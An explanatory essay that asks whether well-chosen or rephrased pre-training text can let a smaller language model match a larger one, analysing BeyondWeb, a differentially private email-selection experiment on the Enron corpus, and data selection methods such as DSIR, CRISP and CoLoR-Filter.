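# Can Better Pre-training Data Replace a Larger Language Model?

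## What would it mean for better data to replace a larger model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece after another. How well it predicts depends mostly on its size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the choice of that text. According to *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025), the usual way to improve a model until 2024 was to make it larger and train it on more text. A competing line of work holds that well-chosen text can replace size, so that a small model trained on it matches a larger one trained on ordinary text.

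A model's size is its number of parameters (N), the numbers that training adjusts. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that trains the model on text for a particular task or domain.

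Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Loss is awkward for comparing training sets because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on training sets released between 2019 and 2025, therefore compares models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

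Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, derives the factor of six from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 8 billion parameters and 180 billion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 8 billion × 180 billion, or about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, to train. After training, the model only makes predictions, so it uses two operations per parameter, or about 16 billion, for each token it reads or writes. This number depends on the model's size but not on how many tokens it was trained on.

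### Why a small model is worth having

Parameters take up memory. *Framing LLM Inference* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB for its parameters alone, at the common precision of two bytes each. That is more memory than any phone and most single graphics cards have. Parameters also limit speed, because the hardware has to read essentially the whole model from memory to write each token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) puts this at 14.2 GB per token for a model of about 7 billion parameters. If the memory delivers 100 GB a second, a single user gets at most seven tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

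Smaller models are usually less accurate. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision, fit into roughly 6.5 GB and passed 80.0% of its attempts. A model with 27 billion parameters passed 98.7%, but needed a workstation-class graphics card and took a median of 79 seconds per attempt. Parameter count is an imperfect guide to speed, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One such model, with 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion in use at a time, passed 93.3% in 23 seconds, though it still had to hold all 35 billion in memory.

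Engineers already make models smaller through model compression. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* describes the three main methods. Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least to its output. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher".

All of these methods start from a large model that somebody has already trained, but data selection does not. *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning* (Yu, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) presents data selection as a tool for model compression because an 82-million-parameter model matched one of 124 million at predicting office email. Yu and colleagues trained the small model from scratch and used the larger one only for comparison, so "compression" here describes the outcome, the same ability in fewer parameters.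 Data selection can also be combined with the other methods. For example, a developer can quantize a small model that learned from well-chosen text. Data selection requires a new pre-training run, however, while pruning can begin from a model somebody else has paid for. Yu and colleagues regard the cost of that run as negligible for email clients and word processors, whose models answer millions or billions of queries a day, but it would not be negligible for a model with few users.

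### Fewer parameters, fewer tokens or less compute

"Better data makes training more efficient" can mean that a model reaches the same score with fewer parameters, fewer training tokens or less training compute. One of these can be true without the others, though people often conflate them. In the invented table below, every run ends with the same benchmark score, 60%.

| Run | Training text | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Saving against run 1 |
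|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unselected | 2 billion | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | (baseline) |
| 2 | Selected | 2 billion | 25 billion | 0.3 × 10²¹ | Tokens and compute |
| 3 | Selected | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.6 × 10²¹ | Parameters and compute |
| 4 | Selected | 0.5 billion | 800 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | Parameters only |
| 5 | Selected | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Tokens only |

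Only runs 3 and 4 bear on whether better data can replace a larger model. Run 2 saves money on training, but its model has 2 billion parameters, like run 1's, so it costs just as much to use and is no easier to fit on a phone. Run 4 costs twice as much to train as the baseline and yields a model a quarter of the size. On its own, though, run 4 is weak evidence, because its model also saw eight times as many tokens. A fair test would also train a half-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens of unselected text. That model might reach 60% too, in which case the longer training, rather than the selection, would explain run 4's result.

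*BeyondWeb* contains real examples of most of these cases. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained models on its own improved text and on RedPajama, a public collection of mostly web text with little curation, and averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.6% after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. A model of the same size reached that score after 23.2 billion tokens of the improved text, which reduced both tokens and compute by a factor of 7.7. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of improved text scored 60.8%, beating the 8-billion-parameter RedPajama model with three eighths of the parameters and compute. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% after a trillion tokens of improved text, so it also beat the RedPajama model, with an eighth of the parameters, 5.6 times as many tokens and about 70% of the compute.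 Long training alone does not explain this last result, because the same small model scored only 50.7% when trained on a trillion tokens of RedPajama.

Much of the other evidence is reported as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute a model needs on the baseline data to reach the same score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over a strong filtered collection. The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* found that public training sets improved by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, at a small training budget. Neither multiplier measures how much smaller a model can be. The second experiment looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens at every budget, so the saving is spread over both. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters were the same for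 old and new text, 12 times less compute would mean about 3.5 times fewer parameters and 3.5 times fewer tokens (3.5 is roughly the square root of 12).

Even discussions of small models confuse the claims. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token training set, as evidence for training small models on well-chosen text. A model of under a billion parameters trained on ClimbMix beat models of similar size trained on far larger unfiltered collections. Because the models were similar in size, the comparison shows a saving in training tokens rather than in parameters.

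### Equivalent size

Measuring how many parameters better data saves requires the equivalent size, which is the size a model trained on the baseline data would need to match a given model trained on selected data. To find it, researchers train a series of models of different sizes on the baseline data and draw a curve through their scores. The equivalent size is the point where that curve reaches the score of the model trained on selected data. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction and calls it "effective parameter size". If f(N) is the score of a reference model with N parameters, a model that scores S has an effective size of f⁻¹(S). Dividing this by the model's actual size gives a multiplier. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026), which measures the value of an added lookup table rather than of data, a multiplier of 1.5 means that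 an ordinary model would have to be 50% larger to reach the same loss.

The figures in *BeyondWeb* allow a rough estimate of equivalent size. With Nemotron-Synth, a rival high-quality training set, as the baseline, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 58.8% and 61.1%. DatologyAI's own 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.8%. A straight line between the two baseline models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 60.8% at about 7 billion parameters, for a multiplier of 2.3. With RedPajama as the baseline, the same DatologyAI model has an equivalent size above 8 billion, but how far above is unknown because the largest RedPajama model scored only 56.6%. An equivalent size therefore means little without knowing the baseline. It may not even exist, because extra parameters help less and less when the supply of baseline tokens is fixed, and a good small model can score higher than a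 baseline model of any size.

The result also depends on how long the larger model trains. Xiao and colleagues have to fix the number of tokens, at one trillion, before their formula gives an answer. DatologyAI's *Train LLMs Faster, Better, and Smaller* shows how much this choice can matter. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on an earlier version of the company's data scored 56.5% after 180 billion tokens, against 54.6% for a 2.7-billion model trained on DCLM, a strong public training set. The company held training compute equal, so the larger model saw only about half as many tokens. With the full 180 billion tokens of DCLM, the larger model scored 56.1%, which cut the small model's lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. Comparing models at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed training budget, but comparing them at equal tokens makes more sense for someone who cares mainly about the cost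 of running the model.

Kocur's experiments address two further difficulties that also apply to data. The first is that a poorly tuned baseline makes any improvement look larger. Kocur initially trained the plain models and the models with the table at the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Searching for the best rate for each kind separately cut the table's advantage by about a third at 47 million parameters. The second difficulty is that models with equal loss may differ in ability, so Kocur also tested the models on factual questions and found no clear gap. At the same loss, the two kinds scored within about 3 percentage points of each other, and two training runs of the same model, started from different random numbers, could differ by as much.

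### Choosing text and writing text

"Better data" covers two different activities, which *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) calls non-transformative and transformative refinement. Data selection is non-transformative because it keeps some documents from a large pool without changing their wording. Transformative refinement uses another model to write synthetic text, either by composing new material on a list of topics, as with artificial textbooks, or by rephrasing existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers.

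Whether the data is selected or generated matters for any claim that it can replace size. Textbooks generated by a model contain some of that model's knowledge, so a small model trained on them may owe part of its ability to a larger one. The formula 6ND also leaves out the compute used to generate the text. Many selection methods use a model too, but only to score text that is already in the pool.

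DatologyAI selected a high-quality part of a web collection and then had a model rephrase it, so the strong results of the 3-billion-parameter model in *BeyondWeb* don't show what selection alone can do. A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the two steps. A 1-billion-parameter model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of selected web text scored 45.5%. When the second pass used rephrased versions of those documents, the score rose to 49.2%. The selection was identical in both runs, so the 3.7-point gain came from the rephrasing.

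### Matching on one task and matching in general

A small model can match a larger one at predicting office email while being far worse at everything else. That is acceptable for an email client, and it is the kind of match Yu and colleagues wanted. It does not show that the small model has the larger one's general ability.

There is some reason to expect data selection to work best with a definite target. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish data that improves the best result a model can reach from data that only gets it to the same result sooner. They argue, from a simplified mathematical model and experiments on language models, that a lasting improvement requires a mismatch between the baseline training text and the target. If the two already match, ordinary training is heading for the best attainable result, and selecting documents can at most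 save tokens. Web text and office email differ a good deal, so selection has a mismatch to correct. However, the argument concerns the limit of unlimited training data, and real training runs stop well short of that, so reaching the same result sooner can be worth a lot of money.

Averages over many benchmarks are a better measure of general ability, but they too can hide tasks on which the smaller model is worse. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter RedPajama model by 4.2 points on average. It led by 11.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but trailed by 2.2 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

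## What did the experiment that called data selection model compression find?

Yu and colleagues wanted a model that suggests the next word as someone writes an email. The model has to be small because late suggestions are useless. It learns most from real emails, but language models memorize parts of their training text, and attackers can extract those parts. A company that trains on its customers' emails needs some protection against that.

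Microsoft's SwiftKey phone keyboard has the same constraints. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, describe a model for it that takes up about 6 MB. They report that models trained only on general text, such as web pages and textbooks, predict typing poorly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any single item of its training data. Take two datasets, X and X′, that differ in one item, and a training procedure A that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

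Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, somebody who inspects the finished model can hardly tell whether a particular email was in the training data. Yu and colleagues set ε to 7.3 and δ to one in ten million for their email models. Since e^7.3 is about 1,480, one item in the training data could make an outcome about 1,480 times more likely. That is a loose guarantee, although it describes the worst case. It covers a single item, which here is a sequence of 256 tokens, longer than most emails. Somebody who wrote hundreds of emails therefore gets weaker protection.

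In ordinary training, each batch of examples determines how the model's parameters change. To meet the guarantee, engineers use private training, which caps each example's influence on that change and then adds random noise to the total. This hides any one person's contribution but also makes it harder for the model to learn from everyone's data. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, report that private training makes each pass over the data 10 to 30 times slower and often reduces accuracy sharply.

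### Using the emails twice

Private training usually starts from a model pre-trained on public text, so that the noisy stage has less to teach. Yu and colleagues used the emails to choose that public text as well. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, with differential privacy, to tell the private emails from public text. Every email sequence serves as a positive example, and five times as many random public sequences serve as negative ones.
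2. Use the classifier to score every sequence in the public pool, and keep the highest-scoring ones until there is enough text.
3. Pre-train a small model from scratch on the chosen text, without any noise.
4. Fine-tune that model on the emails, with differential privacy.

Pre-training causes no further privacy loss, because the emails influence it only through a classifier that already meets the guarantee. The classifier alone has an ε of 0.7, so Yu and colleagues had to raise the noise scale in fine-tuning from 1.00 to 1.03 to stay within the overall limit. The guarantee covers the emails but not the public text. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a model that Google pre-trained with differential privacy, calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private can give a false sense of security.

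The pool was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages totaling about 4 billion tokens. It was already fairly clean, and the developers of GPT-3 had used this kind of text as good examples when they built a quality filter. The classifier therefore measured resemblance to email rather than quality. It separated emails from web text almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed emails and false alarms) of 98.5%. But that task is easy, and the score does not measure how well the classifier ranks one web page against another.

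The selected text was still web text, but a count of common nouns suggests it had somewhat more office vocabulary. Of the 100 most frequent nouns in the emails, 28 were also among the 100 most frequent in OpenWebText, and 39 were among the 100 most frequent in its top-ranked tenth.

### The Enron test

Yu and colleagues used about half a million emails written by employees of the Enron Corporation as a stand-in for private mail, although the emails are public. They turned the emails into about 70,000 sequences and used 80% of them for training. The five models had 21, 45, 82, 124 and 355 million parameters, and all were versions of GPT, a standard design for predicting the next token.

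The researchers pre-trained a model of each size on the two million top-ranked sequences, about 15% of OpenWebText. They compared it with models of the same size pre-trained on two million random sequences and on the whole collection. Every run lasted 100,000 steps of 128 sequences, so training compute at a given size was the same in all three cases and only the text differed. The models trained on two million sequences went through them more than six times, while those trained on the whole collection went through most of it about once.

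The table gives the share of next words that each model predicted correctly after private fine-tuning. The last two columns give equivalent sizes, estimated from those scores by the same interpolation as in the previous section, with the random-text models as the baseline.

| Parameters | Random text | Selected text | Equivalent size on random text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.8% | 33.8% | 30 million | 1.4 |
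| 45 million | 35.0% | 36.1% | 70 million | 1.6 |
| 82 million | 36.5% | 37.5% | 160 million | 2.0 |
| 124 million | 37.2% | 38.4% | 355 million | 2.9 |
| 355 million | 38.4% | 39.4% | above 355 million | unknown |

Yu and colleagues emphasize that a model with 82 million parameters trained with data selection matched one about 1.5 times as large, with 124 million parameters, trained without it. Both models processed the same number of tokens, so the smaller one also took less compute to train, apart from a few hours of computing for the classifier. The smaller model has 6 layers and the larger one has 12 of the same width. The rest of each model, about 39 million parameters, is mostly a vocabulary table, which is the same size in both. Selection therefore made up for having half as many layers, a larger reduction than the ratio of 1.5 suggests.

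The 82-million model scored slightly higher than the 124-million one, which is why the interpolated multiplier is 2.0. The differences are larger than the noise from private training, since five repeats of the fine-tuning varied by at most 0.04 points. But these repeats don't show how much a second pre-training run would have changed the scores.

### Why the multiplier grows

Selection raised accuracy by about the same amount at every model size, between 1.0 and 1.2 points. The multiplier in the last column grows with model size because extra parameters help less and less on random text. Going from 21 to 45 million parameters added 2.2 points, while going from 124 to 355 million added only 1.2.

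Part of that flattening probably comes from the baseline, because a model with 355 million parameters can learn from more varied text than two million sequences repeated six times. The whole of OpenWebText is a fairer comparison, since a developer who didn't select would have no reason to discard 85% of it. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* that at 355 million parameters, the selected text and the whole collection led to the same perplexity in this experiment. The multiplier at that size is therefore about 1 when measured against the whole collection, which means selection saved no parameters.

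This also weakens the most impressive figure in the table, the multiplier of 2.9. It comes from a 124-million-parameter model trained on selected text, which tied with a 355-million model trained on a random 15%. The 355-million model trained on the whole collection presumably did better, so 2.9 is too high. The match between 82 and 124 million looks safer, because Yu and colleagues describe the larger model as having normal pre-training, and models of that size gain less from additional text. But they gave exact scores only for random and selected text and showed the whole-collection results in a chart, so the multiplier of 1.5 against the whole collection is approximate.

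### The test on language understanding

The other experiment used two tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for language understanding. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The experiment used BERT models with 5, 10, 25 and 44 million parameters, which read a whole passage and classify it instead of predicting the next word. The pool was BERT's training text, about 3.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Yu and colleagues selected between 20 million and 2 billion tokens from it for each task, and set ε to 4.

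On SST-2, pre-training on selected text beat pre-training on the entire pool by 4.6 percentage points for the 5-million-parameter model and by 3.7 for the 44-million-parameter model. On MNLI, the gains were 1.4 and 1.8 points. Before selection, the pool shared 44 of the 100 most frequent nouns with MNLI but only 25 with SST-2. Selection raised these numbers to 51 and 40. Selection helped more on the task that the pool resembled less, as the theoretical argument by Wang and colleagues in the previous section would predict.

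A 25-million-parameter model trained on selected text matched or beat the 44-million-parameter baselines, which were about 1.8 times its size. These counts leave out the vocabulary table, on the grounds that the model only looks entries up in it, but a phone would still have to store it. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 entries, which adds some 18 million parameters to the smaller model and 23 million to the larger one, lowering the ratio to about 1.6. The Enron counts include the table, so 1.6 is the better figure to compare with the Enron ratio of 1.5.

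The baselines at 44 million parameters included compressed models from *Differentially Private Model Compression* (Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), which tried to halve the size of BERT while keeping the fine-tuning data private. Their scores, all with ε below 4.25, were as follows.

| Model | Layers | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 12 | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| DistilBERT (distilled on public text beforehand) | 6 | 73.0% | 87.7% |
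| Private distillation | 6 | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| Private pruning of whole layers | 6 | 72.9% | 85.7% |
| Private pruning of individual weights | 12, half the weights removed | 76.8% | 87.6% |

Private distillation helped little. A half-size model that Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned without a teacher scored 71.7% on MNLI and the same 82.7% on SST-2 as the distilled model. Noise in the teacher's training was probably not the main reason, since removing it raised the student's average over four tasks by only 0.8 points. The student's initial weights mattered far more. Students that began with random weights did much worse than students that began with layers copied from BERT, and DistilBERT, which had its own pre-training, did better still. This fits the idea that a small model trained with privacy noise depends heavily on what it learned beforehand.

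Yu and colleagues report that selection beat both DistilBERT and the best compressed model from the earlier work. But it's unclear whether this comparison includes the compressed model that did best on MNLI, where it led the others by almost 4 points. They describe the compressed models as having the same architecture as their own 44-million-parameter model. That description fits the 6-layer models but not this one, which was made by removing individual weights. There was some reason to leave it out, since removing scattered weights doesn't necessarily make a model faster.

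### The comparison with a model of 1.5 billion parameters

The work's largest compression claim concerns GPT2-XL, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu and colleagues noted that their 45-million-parameter model predicted the Enron emails about as well as GPT2-XL, despite being 33 times smaller.

This comparison doesn't measure data selection, because the 45-million-parameter model had trained on tens of thousands of email sequences and was tested on more emails from the same company, while GPT2-XL had never seen the emails. The table above shows that little of the result depended on selection. With random text, the 45-million-parameter model lost 1.1 points, and an 82-million-parameter model scored 36.5%, more than the smaller model with selected text. So a model about 18 times smaller than GPT2-XL could match it without any selection. A fair test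 would have fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the emails too, and GPT2-XL would very likely have scored higher.

Yu and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that small models can match "much larger models". In the version published in 2024, they specified larger models "that do not have access to private data". Both versions describe private learning, rather than data selection alone, as the tool for compression. Private learning here includes both fine-tuning on the emails and choosing web text that resembles them, and fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in the comparison with GPT2-XL.

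Another experiment in the earlier version shows how much such ratios depend on the baseline. Yu and colleagues took a 739-million-parameter model pre-trained on Spanish text and fine-tuned it privately on the English emails. It predicted 37.7% of words correctly, about the same as the 124-million-parameter model with ordinary English pre-training and the 82-million-parameter model pre-trained on selected text. The 82-million-parameter model is 89% smaller than the Spanish one, but the Spanish model is an unrealistic baseline because nobody would pre-train an English email model on Spanish. Spanish pre-training still helped considerably, since a model of the same size with no pre-training scored 17.2%.

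### Without the privacy noise

Most developers do not train with differential privacy, so it matters how much of the gain remains without the added noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the Enron experiment with ordinary fine-tuning. Selected text still beat an equal amount of random text at every model size, but by less than it had with privacy. Its advantage over the whole of OpenWebText shrank as the models grew. Gains on GLUE were also larger with privacy than without.

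There is a plausible reason for this. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), which describes work on Google's phone keyboard, notes that pre-training can teach a model what public and private text have in common. Private fine-tuning can then focus its limited learning capacity on what is peculiar to the private text. Without the noise, the model can learn both directly from the emails, so it matters less whether its pre-training data resembled them.

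The ratios of 1.5 and 1.8 therefore apply to an unusual case, in which the final stage of training is deliberately impaired, and don't estimate what selection would save in an ordinary model. How strict the privacy is seems to matter less than whether there is any, because the gain was similar for every ε Yu and colleagues tried between 2.3 and 10.9.

### The argument from small capacity

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to the limited capacity of small models. For a model with 21 million parameters, training on a random 15% of OpenWebText worked as well for email as training on all of it. They argue that a small model soon stops benefiting from more general text, so the way to improve it is to change the text it is trained on. They relate this to scaling laws, which hold that the best number of training tokens rises with model size.

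The experiment supports a narrower version of this argument. Since every run had the same number of steps, the 21-million model processed as many tokens with the small sample as with the whole collection. The comparison therefore shows that the model did not benefit from more varied text, but longer training might still have helped. In the BERT experiments the amount of text did vary, and more was not always better, but taking more text from a ranked pool also means accepting less relevant text.

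The steady gain of about one point in the Enron table also fits the argument poorly. If selection helped mainly because small models have limited capacity, its advantage over an equal amount of random text should shrink as models grow, but it did not shrink between 21 and 355 million parameters. The smallest model gained nothing from the rest of the collection, while the largest seems to have gained as much from it as from selection. A simpler explanation would be that relevant text helps models of every size, and that larger models can make up for its absence by training on a broader range of text.

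### Later work

In the most direct follow-up, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues used the Enron emails again. They chose how much data to take from each of 16 public sources, rather than ranking individual sequences. They trained a small model on each source, then looked for the weighted average of these models' predictions that best fit a sample of the emails, with noise added for privacy. The weights set each source's share of the pre-training data for a 355-million-parameter model. With ε at 1, the model's perplexity on the emails was 16.8, about 16% lower than the 19.9 of a model trained on equal shares of all 16 sources. The privacy guarantee was stronger than in the earlier experiment because it protected all of a person's emails together.

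So using private data to choose text can still improve a model with 355 million parameters, a size at which ranking OpenWebText did not help. But the baselines differ, and an equal mix of 16 sources is probably easier to beat than OpenWebText, which is already fairly clean. Chen and colleagues also pre-trained only one size of final model, so their result shows an improvement at that size but not how large a model trained on the baseline data would have to be to match their model.

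A study of models that classify chest X-rays supports the idea that the subject of the pre-training data matters a great deal under privacy constraints. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found that, under these constraints, switching between general images and X-rays for pre-training made 2.4 to 3.7 times as much difference, on average, as switching the training method.

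Results are more mixed for phone keyboards, which are close to the use that Yu and colleagues had in mind. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google used large models to filter web text and turn it into something like phone messages, then pre-trained small keyboard models on the result. Before any training on user data, these models predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than models pre-trained on ordinary web text. After private training on user data, they were only slightly better. Some of the text was synthetic, so this is not a test of selection alone, but it suggests that much of the advantage of well-matched text can disappear once a model is trained on real user data.

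The amount of private data may explain why. At SwiftKey, Abouelenin and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model with and without privacy. With data from 1.9 million users, privacy lowered the share of correctly predicted words from 17.05% to 16.31%. With data from 6.8 million users, privacy lowered it by only 0.1 points, because the noise added for privacy matters less when averaged over more people. If selection helps mainly by compensating for that noise, a company with millions of users has less to gain from it than the Enron test suggests. Yu and colleagues reported that models built with their method were serving billions of predictions a day and saving millions of dollars, but they gave no sizes or scores for those models.

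A method of this kind may not work equally well elsewhere. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 recent methods for private training and reproduced the original results of all of them, but only 7 methods delivered their full improvement on new datasets or model designs. They tested only image models, so their study did not include the email experiment.

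## How is useful text picked out of a large pool?

Yu and colleagues found suitable web text with a classifier trained to recognize email. Other researchers rank text by its word frequencies, by its subject, or by how well language models predict it. Any scoring rule has to take little compute because the pools are huge. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running even a 100-million-parameter model over all of it would take about 5 × 10²² operations, more than five times as many as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens.

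Nearly every method also needs a target, which is a sample of text or a set of tasks that the finished model should handle well. The right target is much less obvious for a general-purpose model than for an email program, and the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of method.

### Text that resembles a reference sample

The simplest approach is a classifier, similar to an email spam filter, that estimates the probability that each document in the pool is the same kind of text as a reference sample. Li and colleagues used fastText, a fast classifier whose only inputs are words and short sequences of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half reference text and half random web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the pool.

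Filtering with fastText works only if useful text has a recognizable vocabulary, but it needs little computing power and runs on ordinary processors. It also beat more elaborate filters. Li and colleagues measured performance on 22 tasks, with random guessing scored as 0 and perfect performance as 100. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.2 with the fastText filter, 28.6 when a language model judged whether each document was helpful, and 27.5 with neither.

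The reference text made a larger difference. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the classifier's reference text was Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was instructions with answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Data Selection* that the second classifier gave documents higher scores for words such as "Why", "Question:" and "Answer:", and lower scores for "Comment" and "Posted". This may partly explain the better result, since many benchmarks consist of questions.

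Keeping only the top-scoring documents favors those that look most typical of the reference text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 therefore let in some lower-scoring documents at random. It kept a document if its score, f(x), was above 1 − β, where β was a new random number for each document. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, object that nothing guarantees the selected documents will have the same mix of text as the reference sample. Their method, DSIR, tries to match that mix directly.

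DSIR counts how common each word, and each pair of neighboring words, is in the target sample and in the pool. To keep the calculation small, it sorts them into 10,000 buckets, so some unrelated words share a count. A document's weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of its words and word pairs at the target's frequencies, and q(x) is their probability at the pool's frequencies. Suppose the target is encyclopedia text, in which "century" is four times as common as in the pool and "click" is four times as rare. If everything else is equally common in both, a passage with three uses of "century" and one of "click" has a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16. A passage with two uses of "click" has a weight of 1/16. DSIR then draws passages at random in proportion to their weights, so the first is 256 times as likely to come up in any one draw, but the second still has a chance.

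Xie and colleagues selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, in 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores. The random draw seems to help, since a model trained on the sample averaged 82.3% on GLUE, compared with 81.4% for one trained on the highest-weighted passages. DSIR's obvious weakness is that it ignores meaning and almost all word order.

A method from 2026 uses even less information. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare single words only. If Q(w) is the share of word w in the target and P(w) its share in the pool, the mismatch between them is

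H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w).

They calculate how much removing each document would change the mismatch, and discard the documents that contribute most to it. They built this filter to study the effect of word overlap, not for general use, but it beat DSIR on the target tasks. They attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a bias related to document length. This bias probably arises because DSIR's weight is a product over all the words in a document, so long documents get extreme weights. Xie and colleagues had worked with pieces of equal length.

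Word counts also miss passages that treat the same subject in different words. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, group text by meaning instead. Their method, CRISP, is for developers who have very little target text:

1. Cut the pool into passages of 1,024 tokens. Use a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
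2. Group passages with similar embeddings into clusters, about 260,000 of them in most of the experiments.
3. Assign the target examples to the same clusters and count how many fall into each.
4. During training, pick a cluster at random in proportion to its count, then pick a random passage of the pool from that cluster.

If 2% of the target examples fall into a cluster that holds 0.01% of the pool, the model trains on text from that cluster 200 times as often as it otherwise would. The target examples only set the proportions, so a few hundred thousand tokens of them can be enough. CRISP assumes that, within a cluster, the pool's text is as useful as the target's. That is implausible if the clusters are few and broad, but if there are too many, a small target sample is too small to estimate how often each should appear. With 16.7 million clusters, the model predicted the questions in the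 target sample better than other questions from the same exam, a sign that it had fitted the sample too closely.

The most compute-intensive part of CRISP is embedding the whole pool, which here had over 30 trillion tokens, but the same embeddings can be reused for any later target. The method also needs a large pool. When Grangier and colleagues cut theirs to 120 billion tokens, the model trained on the average passage 22 times, and the benefit disappeared.

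### Scores from a language model's loss

Another family of methods selects text using the loss of one or more language models. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on a random part of the pool. They measured its perplexity on all the remaining documents and kept the half that fell within a chosen range. The idea is that a document's difficulty for a small model indicates its usefulness to a larger one.

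Very predictable text may be boilerplate and very unpredictable text may be garbled, so it's not obvious which range of perplexity to keep. Ankner and colleagues tried low, medium and high perplexity. The high half worked best for the Pile, which comes mostly from curated sources, and the middle half worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages.

Training the reference model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6ND formula. On the Pile, that training and the scoring would use more than half of the compute that selection saved for a 1-billion-parameter model, but less than a fifth of the savings for a 3-billion-parameter model. The compute used for selection therefore matters most for small models, unless a developer can spread it over several training runs.

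Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, use the change in a document's loss after a model has learned about the target. They train a small general model on random text from the pool, then fine-tune a copy of it on target text. Each document's score is its loss under the tuned copy minus its loss under the general model:

score(x) = −log p_tuned(x) − (−log p_general(x)).

The documents with the lowest scores go into the training set. Suppose the target is books and the pool contains two documents of equal length, with these invented losses per token.

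| Document | Loss under general model | Loss under tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website's cookie notice | 1.5 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| A memoir of a sea voyage | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

CoLoR-Filter selects the memoir, which became easier to predict after the model was trained on some books. A filter that kept low-perplexity text would select the cookie notice instead, since both models predict it easily. CoLoR-Filter's score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, so the method resembles DSIR with language models in place of word counts.

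CoLoR-Filter uses small models to select training text for a larger one. In the main experiments, models with 150 million parameters selected text for one with 1.2 billion. The method scores each document separately, so it could select many copies of the same good page unless the developer removes duplicates first.

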